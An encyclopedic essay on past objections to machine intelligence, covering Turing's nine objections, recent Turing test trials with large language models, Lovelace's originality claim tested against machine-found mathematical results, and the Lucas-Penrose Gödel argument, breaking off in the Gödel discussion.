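# Past Objections to Machine Intelligence: What Became of Them and What They Teach Today

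## What an objection claims and how its fate can be judged

Objections to machine intelligence are arguments that machines cannot be intelligent, cannot do some task that needs intelligence, or cannot pose the danger that others see in them. They predate the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could originate nothing. Since then philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued that machines cannot see mathematical truth, translate, use intuition, understand what they process or have aims of their own. Some critics found obstacles that held up artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, while others claimed limits that machines have since passed. People make similar arguments today about what AI can do and whether it is dangerous, so the fate of the old objections bears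 on how far to trust the new ones.

### The imitation game and Turing's nine objections

The British mathematician Alan Turing collected nine objections in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and answered each. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man. Most people now use "Turing test" to mean a simpler version in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

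The choice of conversation was a concession to Turing's critics. He had earlier favoured chess as the testing ground, as Gonçalves recounts in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). But the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because people can write down its rules, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that speech is what divides human from animal intelligence. Turing moved the contest onto their ground. His nine objections, in his order, were these:

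1. Theological: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings and not to machines.
2. Heads in the sand: thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that they cannot exist.
3. Mathematical: theorems of logic prove that every computer must fail on some questions, and the human mind has no such limit.
4. Consciousness: a machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything is not the equal of a brain.
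5. Various disabilities: a machine will never do X, where X may be falling in love, learning from experience or enjoying strawberries and cream.
6. Lady Lovelace's: a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.
7. Continuity of the nervous system: nerves vary smoothly and digital computers move in steps, so a computer cannot mimic a brain.
8. Informality of behaviour: no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation, so people are not machines.
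9. Extrasensory perception: some people have telepathy or clairvoyance, and a computer has neither.

The mathematical objection, Lovelace's objection, and the arguments from consciousness, disabilities and informality all have defenders today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* still treats Turing's answer to the argument from continuity as doubtful, but few people base a case against AI on that argument. The encyclopedia also points out that the "heads in the sand" objection was only a set of fears about being surpassed or dominated by thinking machines, never an argument that machines cannot think. People still give those fears as reasons not to build such machines, which is a different and more serious argument.

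The other two have dropped out of the debate, but not because of anything a machine did. Turing answered the theological objection on its own terms by arguing that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he saw fit. Believing in souls therefore does not imply that machines cannot think. Turing's argument does not show that machines have souls, and nothing a computer did afterwards could have shown it either. Many people still believe in an immaterial soul, but they no longer offer it as a reason to expect a program to fail at something.

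Turing took the objection from extrasensory perception seriously. He called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" and the argument "quite a strong one". He imagined an interrogator asking a man and a computer for the suits of 400 hidden cards. The man, who is telepathic, names 130 correctly, while the computer gets about 104 by guessing, so the interrogator can tell them apart. Turing's remedy was a "telepathy-proof room". The objection lost its support when later experimenters failed to reproduce the results that had impressed him, although nobody proved that telepathy is impossible. An objection to AI can thus disappear because of findings in a field unrelated to computing.

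### Symbolic AI, neural networks and large language models

Many objections targeted one way of building AI, so it helps to distinguish the main ones. Symbolic AI, dominant until the 1980s, uses explicit symbols and rules that people write for handling them. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, had symbols for "red", "block" and "pick up" and could follow an order to pick up a big red block. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh note in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that it could not use those concepts outside its small world of blocks.

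A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting skill is spread across the weights, where it is hard to interpret. Turing expected something similar of any learning machine, whose teacher would be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

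A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. To do this well over a vast range of writing, it has to learn grammar, facts and styles of argument. Developers then train it further to answer questions, reason and act. Users steer it with a prompt, a written instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts.

### Four kinds of objection

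To claim a limit in principle is to claim that no machine of a stated kind could ever do a task. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made such a claim in 1961, when he used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. Faster hardware does not refute a claim of this kind. Its opponents must either build a machine that does the task or find a mistake in the proof.

A limit of a method is the narrower claim that one way of building AI will fail at a task, though other ways may succeed. Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, argued in 1965 that the programs of his day would fail to handle the ambiguity of ordinary language. If they did fail, and a neural network later succeeded, he would have been right about the method. Dreyfus also suggested that progress would need machines that are not digital, and the success of a neural network running on a digital computer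 would count against that.

When Jefferson demanded that a machine write its sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt," he was making a claim about the machine's inner nature, that it lacks understanding or consciousness however well it performs.

The remaining kind of objection is about timing: it claims that a task is further off than enthusiasts think. Dreyfus also made a claim of this kind in his 1965 paper, where he wrote that decent chess programs were still a long way off, and he was right. Such claims can only be settled by waiting, and forecasters on both sides have done badly with them. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts did no better than anyone else.

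The same sentence can express any of the four kinds of claim. If "Computers cannot understand language" means that no computer could ever perform well with language, one computer that converses well proves it false. If it is about hand-written rules, it may still be true. A critic who means it about inner nature need not be persuaded by the same conversation, and one who meant "not in this decade" may have been right at the time. Much of the disagreement over whether the critics were right arises because people have different versions in mind.

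### Four verdicts

An objection is refuted when a machine does what the objection said no machine could do, or when someone finds a fault in the reasoning. The first refutation is stronger. Turing listed learning from experience among the supposed disabilities of machines, and neural networks now do it, so that claim is false. A fault in the reasoning only removes the support for a conclusion, which may still be true for some other reason.

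An objection is partly vindicated when the critic was right about a real obstacle or a failing method but wrong about how far the limit reached. Armstrong and colleagues judge Dreyfus in roughly this way. They find him astonishingly perceptive for 1965 and wrong mostly where he pushed his points to extremes.

An objection is "abandoned" if people no longer argue it but nobody has shown it to be false. Because it may still be true, it can come back, and it deserves less weight as a precedent than an objection that a machine overturned.

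Some objections are untouched by performance because they are framed so that no machine's success or failure could count for or against them. The standard example is the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument. He granted that a program might behave in every way like a person but denied that it would understand anything. Philosophers may still find such an argument sound or unsound by examining its steps, but it gives no reason to predict that a machine will fail.

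The parts of an objection can receive different verdicts, and people tend to reinterpret them after the event. Gonçalves describes one example, the "AI effect", in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025): people assume that a task needs intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it never did once a machine succeeds. The opposite error is the "ELIZA effect", named after a simple 1960s chatbot in which users saw a mind. Judging critics by what they wrote at the time guards against both errors. Dreyfus, for example, later maintained that he had never called the achievements of AI impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues rely instead on his 1965 text, which strongly suggests a limit on progress.

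### Drawing a testable claim out of a philosophical argument

Few philosophical critics wrote down what they expected machines to fail at, so Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to infer it. They define a prediction as any statement about future AI that observation could show to be false, including conditional statements and proofs of impossibility. They then ask which outcomes a critic's argument would rule out if it were sound. If the argument rules out nothing, they look at the intuitions behind it, and they accept that the critic may reject the prediction they derive.

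Armstrong and colleagues' rule is to find the most reasonable version of a claim that observation could contradict, and only then ask whether it is true. This guards against opponents who exaggerate the claim to make it easy to refute, and supporters who weaken it until nothing could refute it. Lucas's argument shows how much of an objection may be lost in the process. He concludes that minds are not machines but names no practical task at which a machine must fail, so it would be wrong to say he predicted that machines would be bad at chess or translation. Armstrong and colleagues extract only the far milder forecast that "self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

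Bruce Edmonds built on the "No Free Lunch" theorems from the mathematics of learning to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This places almost no limit on future AI, though it may at first seem to rule AI out altogether. The possible circumstances include endless worlds that nobody will ever meet, so the result still allows for a program that beats every human being in every situation a human being could encounter.

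The other half of the method is to look for the author's unstated assumptions, since the real disagreement is often about them. But this search can also add assumptions the author never made. Armstrong and colleagues start from Searle's belief that brains understand and programs do not, and derive a forecast that, of two teams racing to pass the Turing test, the one building with brain-like components should have the better chance. The forecast depends on a premise they add, that understanding is hard to fake. The premise is reasonable, but Searle's argument does not need it. A win for the team with ordinary computers would therefore cast doubt on the added premise but not on Searle's conclusion.

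### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

Predictions that machines would succeed should be judged the same way, and Turing's is exact enough to make this easy. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" people could program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so a machine that could still be told apart from a person would meet the forecast if it fooled the interrogator in at least three games out of ten. The forecast is also separate from the test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the five minutes and the 70 per cent can be changed, and a missed date would not make the game a bad measure.

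Turing's prediction did not come true on time. Around 2000, fairly unsubtle questions were enough to identify the programs that competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest. Success was claimed for PC Therapist, which fooled half of its judges in 1991, and for Eugene Goostman, which fooled a third in 2014, nominally enough to meet Turing's limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discounts both results because the trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

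The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better trial in 2025 and published it as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

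The machines included GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, each given one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The test also included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

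| Machine | Judged human by students | Judged human by online participants | Correct identifications, both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 79% |

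With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73% of its games, so interrogators picked it as the human well over twice as often as they picked the real person. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 still passed in 59% of games, compared with 17% for ELIZA. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in Finnish, though only 36 people completed that experiment.

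The persona prompt is the weak point. Gonçalves accepts that language models now pass the test, but he also argues that Turing meant to exclude any machine engineered specially to pass it, and an instruction to play a slangy introvert comes close to that. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that a model with none would reveal that it was an AI. The dispute matters less if the test is judged by Turing's own figure of 70 per cent. Even with the plain prompt, interrogators identified both models correctly less often than that overall, although the students alone slightly exceeded it. The figure is also a low bar, since the online participants identified ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, correctly only 73 per cent of the time, three points above it.

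Turing was therefore right that digital computers could do this, but his date was about 25 years too early. He also underestimated the memory needed, at least for the machines that have done it so far. His figure was 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. Even at one binary digit per weight, the LLaMa model's 405 billion weights would take up about 400 times as much.

The result refutes any critic of 1949 who held that no machine could keep up its side of an ordinary conversation, but it doesn't address Jefferson's demand for felt emotion. The interrogators also didn't probe very hard for intellect. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Turing's second forecast, that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking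 "without expecting to be contradicted", has still not come true.

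## Lovelace in 1843: a machine cannot originate anything

Ada Lovelace made her remark in the last of seven notes she added to her translation of the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea's French article on the Analytical Engine. The English version, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, begins by dividing mathematics into mechanical work, which follows fixed laws, and work that needs reasoning. Lovelace's remark follows Menabrea's division.

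Babbage planned the Engine as a general-purpose calculator. Punched cards would control which operations a "mill" performed on the numbers in a "store". Lovelace thought that such a machine could handle anything expressible in symbols, and she suggested in Note A that it might compose music. In Note G she worked out how it would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many branches of mathematics. She also warned against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. She wrote in *Notes by the Translator*, "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She did expect it to help science indirectly, because rearranging formulas for the machine would help people see them in new ways.

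Lovelace was describing one machine, but later readers have drawn three general claims from the passage: that a machine only follows orders, that it can never surprise its makers, and that its makers deserve the credit for whatever it produces.

The claim about orders is ambiguous. If it means only that a computer carries out its program, nothing a machine does could disprove it. The reading worth testing takes the words "know how" seriously and says that a machine can do only what people already know how to do. The claim about surprise is easier to test, since makers can say what they expected. Credit is a matter of custom and judgement, and a machine's performance affects it only indirectly.

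"Originate" is also ambiguous. *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) describes the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between what is new to the person who thinks of it and what is new in history. A schoolchild who rediscovers a theorem is original only in the personal sense. Lovelace's phrase about anticipating truths suggests the historical sense, and her example was mathematics. A machine that reached an important mathematical truth before any person did would therefore contradict the general version of her claim.

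### Turing on surprise and learning

Turing thought that Lovelace had lacked evidence that machines could do more. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could run any program that a modern computer can. In practice, Babbage's store was far too small for that. But if the Engine could never originate anything even with unlimited storage and time, no other digital computer could either.

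On surprise, Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry. This reply is weak as it stands, since a pocket calculator will surprise anyone who multiplies carelessly. Turing expected the objection that such surprises come from the person's own mind and bring the machine no credit, and he answered that the same is true when a book or another person surprises us. His better point was that people wrongly assume that knowing a fact means immediately knowing everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but centuries of study have not exhausted their consequences. Similarly, a programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do.

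Turing went further in his reply about learning. He proposed to build a program like a child's mind and teach it with rewards and punishments. The programmer's orders would determine how the machine changed, but its later behaviour would also depend on what happened to it. He doubted that people were so different, and asked who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". But in 1950 he had hardly any learning programs to point to, and he accepted that only experiment could settle the matter.

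### A stricter test

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They complained that the Turing test had encouraged programmers to build systems that merely trick people. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces something and its designer cannot explain how it did so. The machine must be able to repeat the process, which rules out hardware faults. The designer may also use everything they know about the system, which rules out the kind of surprise that Turing attributed to his own hasty calculations.

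This test makes the demand for surprise more rigorous, but it is a poor standard of originality because it measures the designer's ignorance. The developers of a large language model cannot trace why it produced a particular sentence, whether the sentence is brilliant, dull or mistaken. If they later learned to trace it, the machine would no longer count as original, although neither it nor the sentence had changed. Nobody would say that Mozart originated nothing if neurologists could explain how he composed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, objected that the test has no clear or measurable parameters, according to R&D World. In his version, a judge sets constraints and the machine must create something that meets them. That is easier to run, but because the judge supplies the task, passing shows skill in carrying out a commission. For Lovelace's claim, it is more useful to ask what people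 knew beforehand and what they gave the machine.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began writing programs to play checkers (draughts) around 1950. His program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move.

The program learned in two ways. First, it stored positions with their scores. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could use that score, which already took several further moves into account, and so in effect look further ahead. Second, it adjusted the weights. It compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and if the two differed, it changed the weights to bring the immediate score closer to the look-ahead score. It practised against a second version of itself, and Samuel reported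 in 1959 that eight to ten hours of play were enough for it to play better than he did.

Samuel could not have ordered the program to make those moves, since he did not know them. The claim that a machine can do only what its makers know how to do was therefore false by 1959, at least for checkers. But he had supplied the list of features the program chose from, and he admitted he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own.

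In 1962 Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, in a single game that became famous. The win showed that a learning program could beat a good player as well as beating its author. But the program had not mastered checkers. Nealey won a return match, and in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four of his games against it by mail. Samuel did not think the program had a will of its own, and in 1960 he used Lovelace's premise to reassure people who feared machines.

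### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where professionals would normally have chosen the third or fourth. Some commentators thought this was a mistake, but the stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

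DeepMind had first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict where a person would play. The program then improved by playing against itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo combined the two networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. After the second game, David Silver, who led the research, looked up the program's estimate of the chance that a human would play move 37 and found that it was about one in 10,000.

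That figure rules out the possibility that AlphaGo was copying people, because the part of the program that had learned from people rated the move as very unlikely. The search and the experience of self-play outweighed that estimate. However, the figure doesn't measure the move's quality, since many terrible moves would get an equally low estimate. AlphaGo also gave odds of about one in 10,000 to the move that turned the fourth game in Lee's favor, the only game he won.

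Samuel had chosen his program's features, whereas AlphaGo's networks learned their own patterns from the positions. But people still chose the game, and its rules define exactly what counts as winning. A critic could accept move 37 as original and still doubt that a machine would find anything new where success is harder to recognise.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Some other distances in the grid occur more often. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has sixteen others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives nearly 8*n* pairs.

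By choosing such numbers well, Erdős reached about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ stays fixed as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

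The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* in which *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept to this number system and brought in more and more primes. The model instead fixed the primes and moved through ever more complicated number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments by nine mathematicians, Sawin explains why people had not tried this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to pick one other number system and take more and more points in it. That gives the same bound whichever system one picks, so there was no sign that changing systems would help.

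People posed the question, and OpenAI's staff included it in a collection of Erdős problems they were using to test the model. The model, a general-purpose one with no special training for this task, produced the mathematics of the proof in one attempt. People then checked the proof, improved its presentation with the help of OpenAI's coding agent, and simplified the argument. Earlier mathematicians had supplied much of the machinery, including the sequences of number systems that the proof needs.

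The idea's originality is a matter of degree. In *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The research group Epoch AI likewise found in November 2026 that models reused existing ideas when given Epoch's own research tasks. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. He guesses that the list would be fairly short here, beginning with "look for a counterexample", and that a related proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a much longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's proof, but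 adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them.

Others among the nine are more impressed. Arul Shankar read the record of the model's reasoning, which shows it trying ideas from many areas before settling on the one that worked, and he credits it with "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample and failed, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Much good human mathematics also applies known tools in a new place, so a standard that excludes this proof would exclude much work that people call original. Gowers would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation.

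### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later a machine overturned another old belief. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, no two points that are close enough together end up in the same place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be undone by another polynomial map. A map that can be undone never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

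On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the answer is no. The counterexample, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker by the next day. The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables.

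*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains that the example is easy to check but looked almost impossible to find. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

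Mathematicians soon found a geometric reason why it works. In Tao's version, one multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. If the linear factor's root is well away from the other two, a slight change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root came from the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore three-to-one overall, although no two neighbouring pairs have the same product. Each pair has five coefficients, and Tao imposes two conditions to reduce the number of dimensions to three. With the right conditions, the remaining pairs form ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

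In his announcement, Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anthropic's staff had also given Fable an encouraging prompt. It is less clear what else Alpöge contributed, so this case is weaker evidence of a machine working alone than the unit distance proof.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not tell how Alpöge had found the map, so he set out to show how a person might have done it. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he makes the simplest choice at each step and arrives at essentially the same map. However, he already knew the map and started from the form of its third coordinate. His derivation shows that the discovery needed no advanced mathematics, but not how the model made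 it, which is the question in the Lovelace test. Even if it did show this, the discovery would be no less new.

### Verdict on the three claims

The claim that a machine only follows orders is true in the sense that a computer carries out its program, however well it performs. But the claim is false if it means that a machine can do only what people already know how to do. Samuel's program is a counterexample in checkers, and the unit distance proof is one in mathematics, where Lovelace had said that the Engine could not anticipate truths. Neither contradicts what she wrote about the actual Engine.

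Better evidence than Turing's hasty sums also refutes the claim that machines never surprise their makers. In one case, a member of Anthropic's staff who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. The model failed to prove it, although a proof made with AI followed in November 2026. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model, while trying, raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, a result nobody had asked it for.

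The claim that a machine's makers deserve the credit for its work is still disputed. If they deserve the credit for everything their machine does, it is hard to see why teachers do not deserve it for everything their pupils do. Earlier mathematicians may also deserve some of the credit. Wood notes that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. When a person leaves out such work, readers assume they did not know of it, but a model has in some sense read all of it. Mathematicians are still working out how to divide the credit. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) claims the main idea and framework for himself and says that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing.

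People also chose the problems. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions and points out that famous conjectures are named after the people who posed them. This objection is narrower than Lovelace's and may not last. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions soon. Claude's result on the zeros is only slight evidence for that, since mathematicians had been trying to raise the same figure for decades. It would be stronger evidence if a machine posed a question unprompted and mathematicians then thought it worth years of their own work.

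## Lucas and Penrose: Gödel's theorem and mathematical truth

Lovelace asserted without proof that the Analytical Engine could not anticipate mathematical truths. In 1961, J. R. Lucas thought he had a proof that covered every possible machine, based on a theorem that Gödel published in 1931. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later built on the same theorem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, such an argument, if sound, would refute the influential theory that the human mind is a computer.

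### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, so exact that a machine could check each step. The system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system containing simple arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

He found such a statement by giving every statement and every proof in the system, *F*, a code number. Being a proof of a certain statement then becomes a relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. Let Prov(*x*) be the formula for "the statement with code number *x* has a proof in *F*", and let ⌜*G*⌝ be the code number of *G*. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G*(*F*) for which *F* proves:

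*G*(*F*) ↔ ¬Prov(⌜*G*(*F*)⌝)

In words, *G*(*F*) is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. If *F* did prove it, a proof would exist, and because *F* can verify any particular proof, *F* would also prove Prov(⌜*G*(*F*)⌝). But *F* would derive its negation from *G*(*F*), so *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore does not prove *G*(*F*), which makes *G*(*F*) true. Logicians call this use of self-reference diagonalisation.

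The reasoning is simple enough for *F* to carry out. If Con(*F*) is the arithmetical formula for "*F* is consistent", then *F* proves:

Con(*F*) → *G*(*F*)

If *F* also proved Con(*F*), it would prove *G*(*F*), which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, a result known as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument

The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has six steps:

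1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions. Written down as rules and axioms, they make up a formal system *F*, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, this machine cannot produce *G*(*F*) as true.
4. A human mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G*(*F*) is true.
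5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
6. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

Turing's theorem about the limits of computers is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines directly. But Lucas (2003) later explained in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that Gödel's theorem gave him "something more". It supplies a true sentence, so the mind appears to succeed where the machine fails.

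Adding *G*(*F*) to the machine's axioms does not get around the theorem, because it produces a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Programming the machine to go on adding Gödel sentences for ever does not help either, because the rule for adding them is part of the machine, and the enlarged system has yet another Gödel sentence. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which the believer in machine minds names a machine first and may change it as often as he likes, but Lucas always moves last.

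Turing had dismissed such a victory in advance as a "petty triumph" over one machine, since nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines were the same, not which was superior. He admitted that the question the machine fails on is trivial, but one difference was enough for his purpose, provided it was unavoidable.

### Where the argument breaks

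The problem is the claim that a mind can see that *G*(*F*) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G*(*F*) is true *if* *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove this conditional too. To assert *G*(*F*) outright, a person must also know that *F* is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Lucas concedes that there is "no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency and that people can only examine the machine to see whether it appears consistent.

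People have very good grounds for believing that some systems are consistent. Mathematicians can prove in set theory that elementary arithmetic is consistent, though a machine that works in set theory can prove it too. Lucas needs the same confidence about a far larger system, one that yields everything a human mathematician would accept. Nobody has written such a system down, and experts have misjudged much simpler ones. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, published axioms that he thought were laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that they led to a contradiction.

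*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to conscious computers, gives a short version of the argument in which the gap is easy to see. It starts from the premise that insightful people can intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems and concludes that they can know it for "most any" consistent system. Even that would not be enough, because the argument depends on knowing the consistency of one particular system, the one that matches the person's own mind.

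In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and offered a sentence for comparison: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without contradiction. This does not show that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

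Lucas's best reply was that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. He argued that people must assume they are broadly consistent to think at all, and that they give up a contradiction when they find one. Anyone who offers a machine as a model of a sane mind must therefore grant that the machine is consistent too.

This reply holds the mind and the machine to different standards. If producing a statement as true means proving it from axioms, neither produces *G*(*F*). If accepting it on good informal grounds is enough, a machine could do that too. Lucas would then count everything the machine accepts on such grounds among its theorems and construct a new Gödel sentence for the whole set. But that set would include every belief the machine finds reasonable, and we can no longer safely assume that those beliefs are all consistent.

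*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and argues that a machine can verify its own consistency. It claims that ordinary arithmetic can verify, for each of its actual derivations, that it does not end in a contradiction, and that the mathematician David Hilbert meant no more than this by consistency. Logicians may dispute that reading, but the case against Lucas does not depend on it, because Putnam's objection holds even if the machine can prove nothing about its own consistency.

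### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Turing drew on this restriction in a 1947 lecture, where he argued that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but that theorems such as Gödel's set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that any statement can be proved in an inconsistent formal system, whereas people reject many statements. He described human inconsistencies as "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. This is a good answer to the suggestion that people are thoroughly inconsistent, but Turing's machine is different because it makes mistakes and corrects them.

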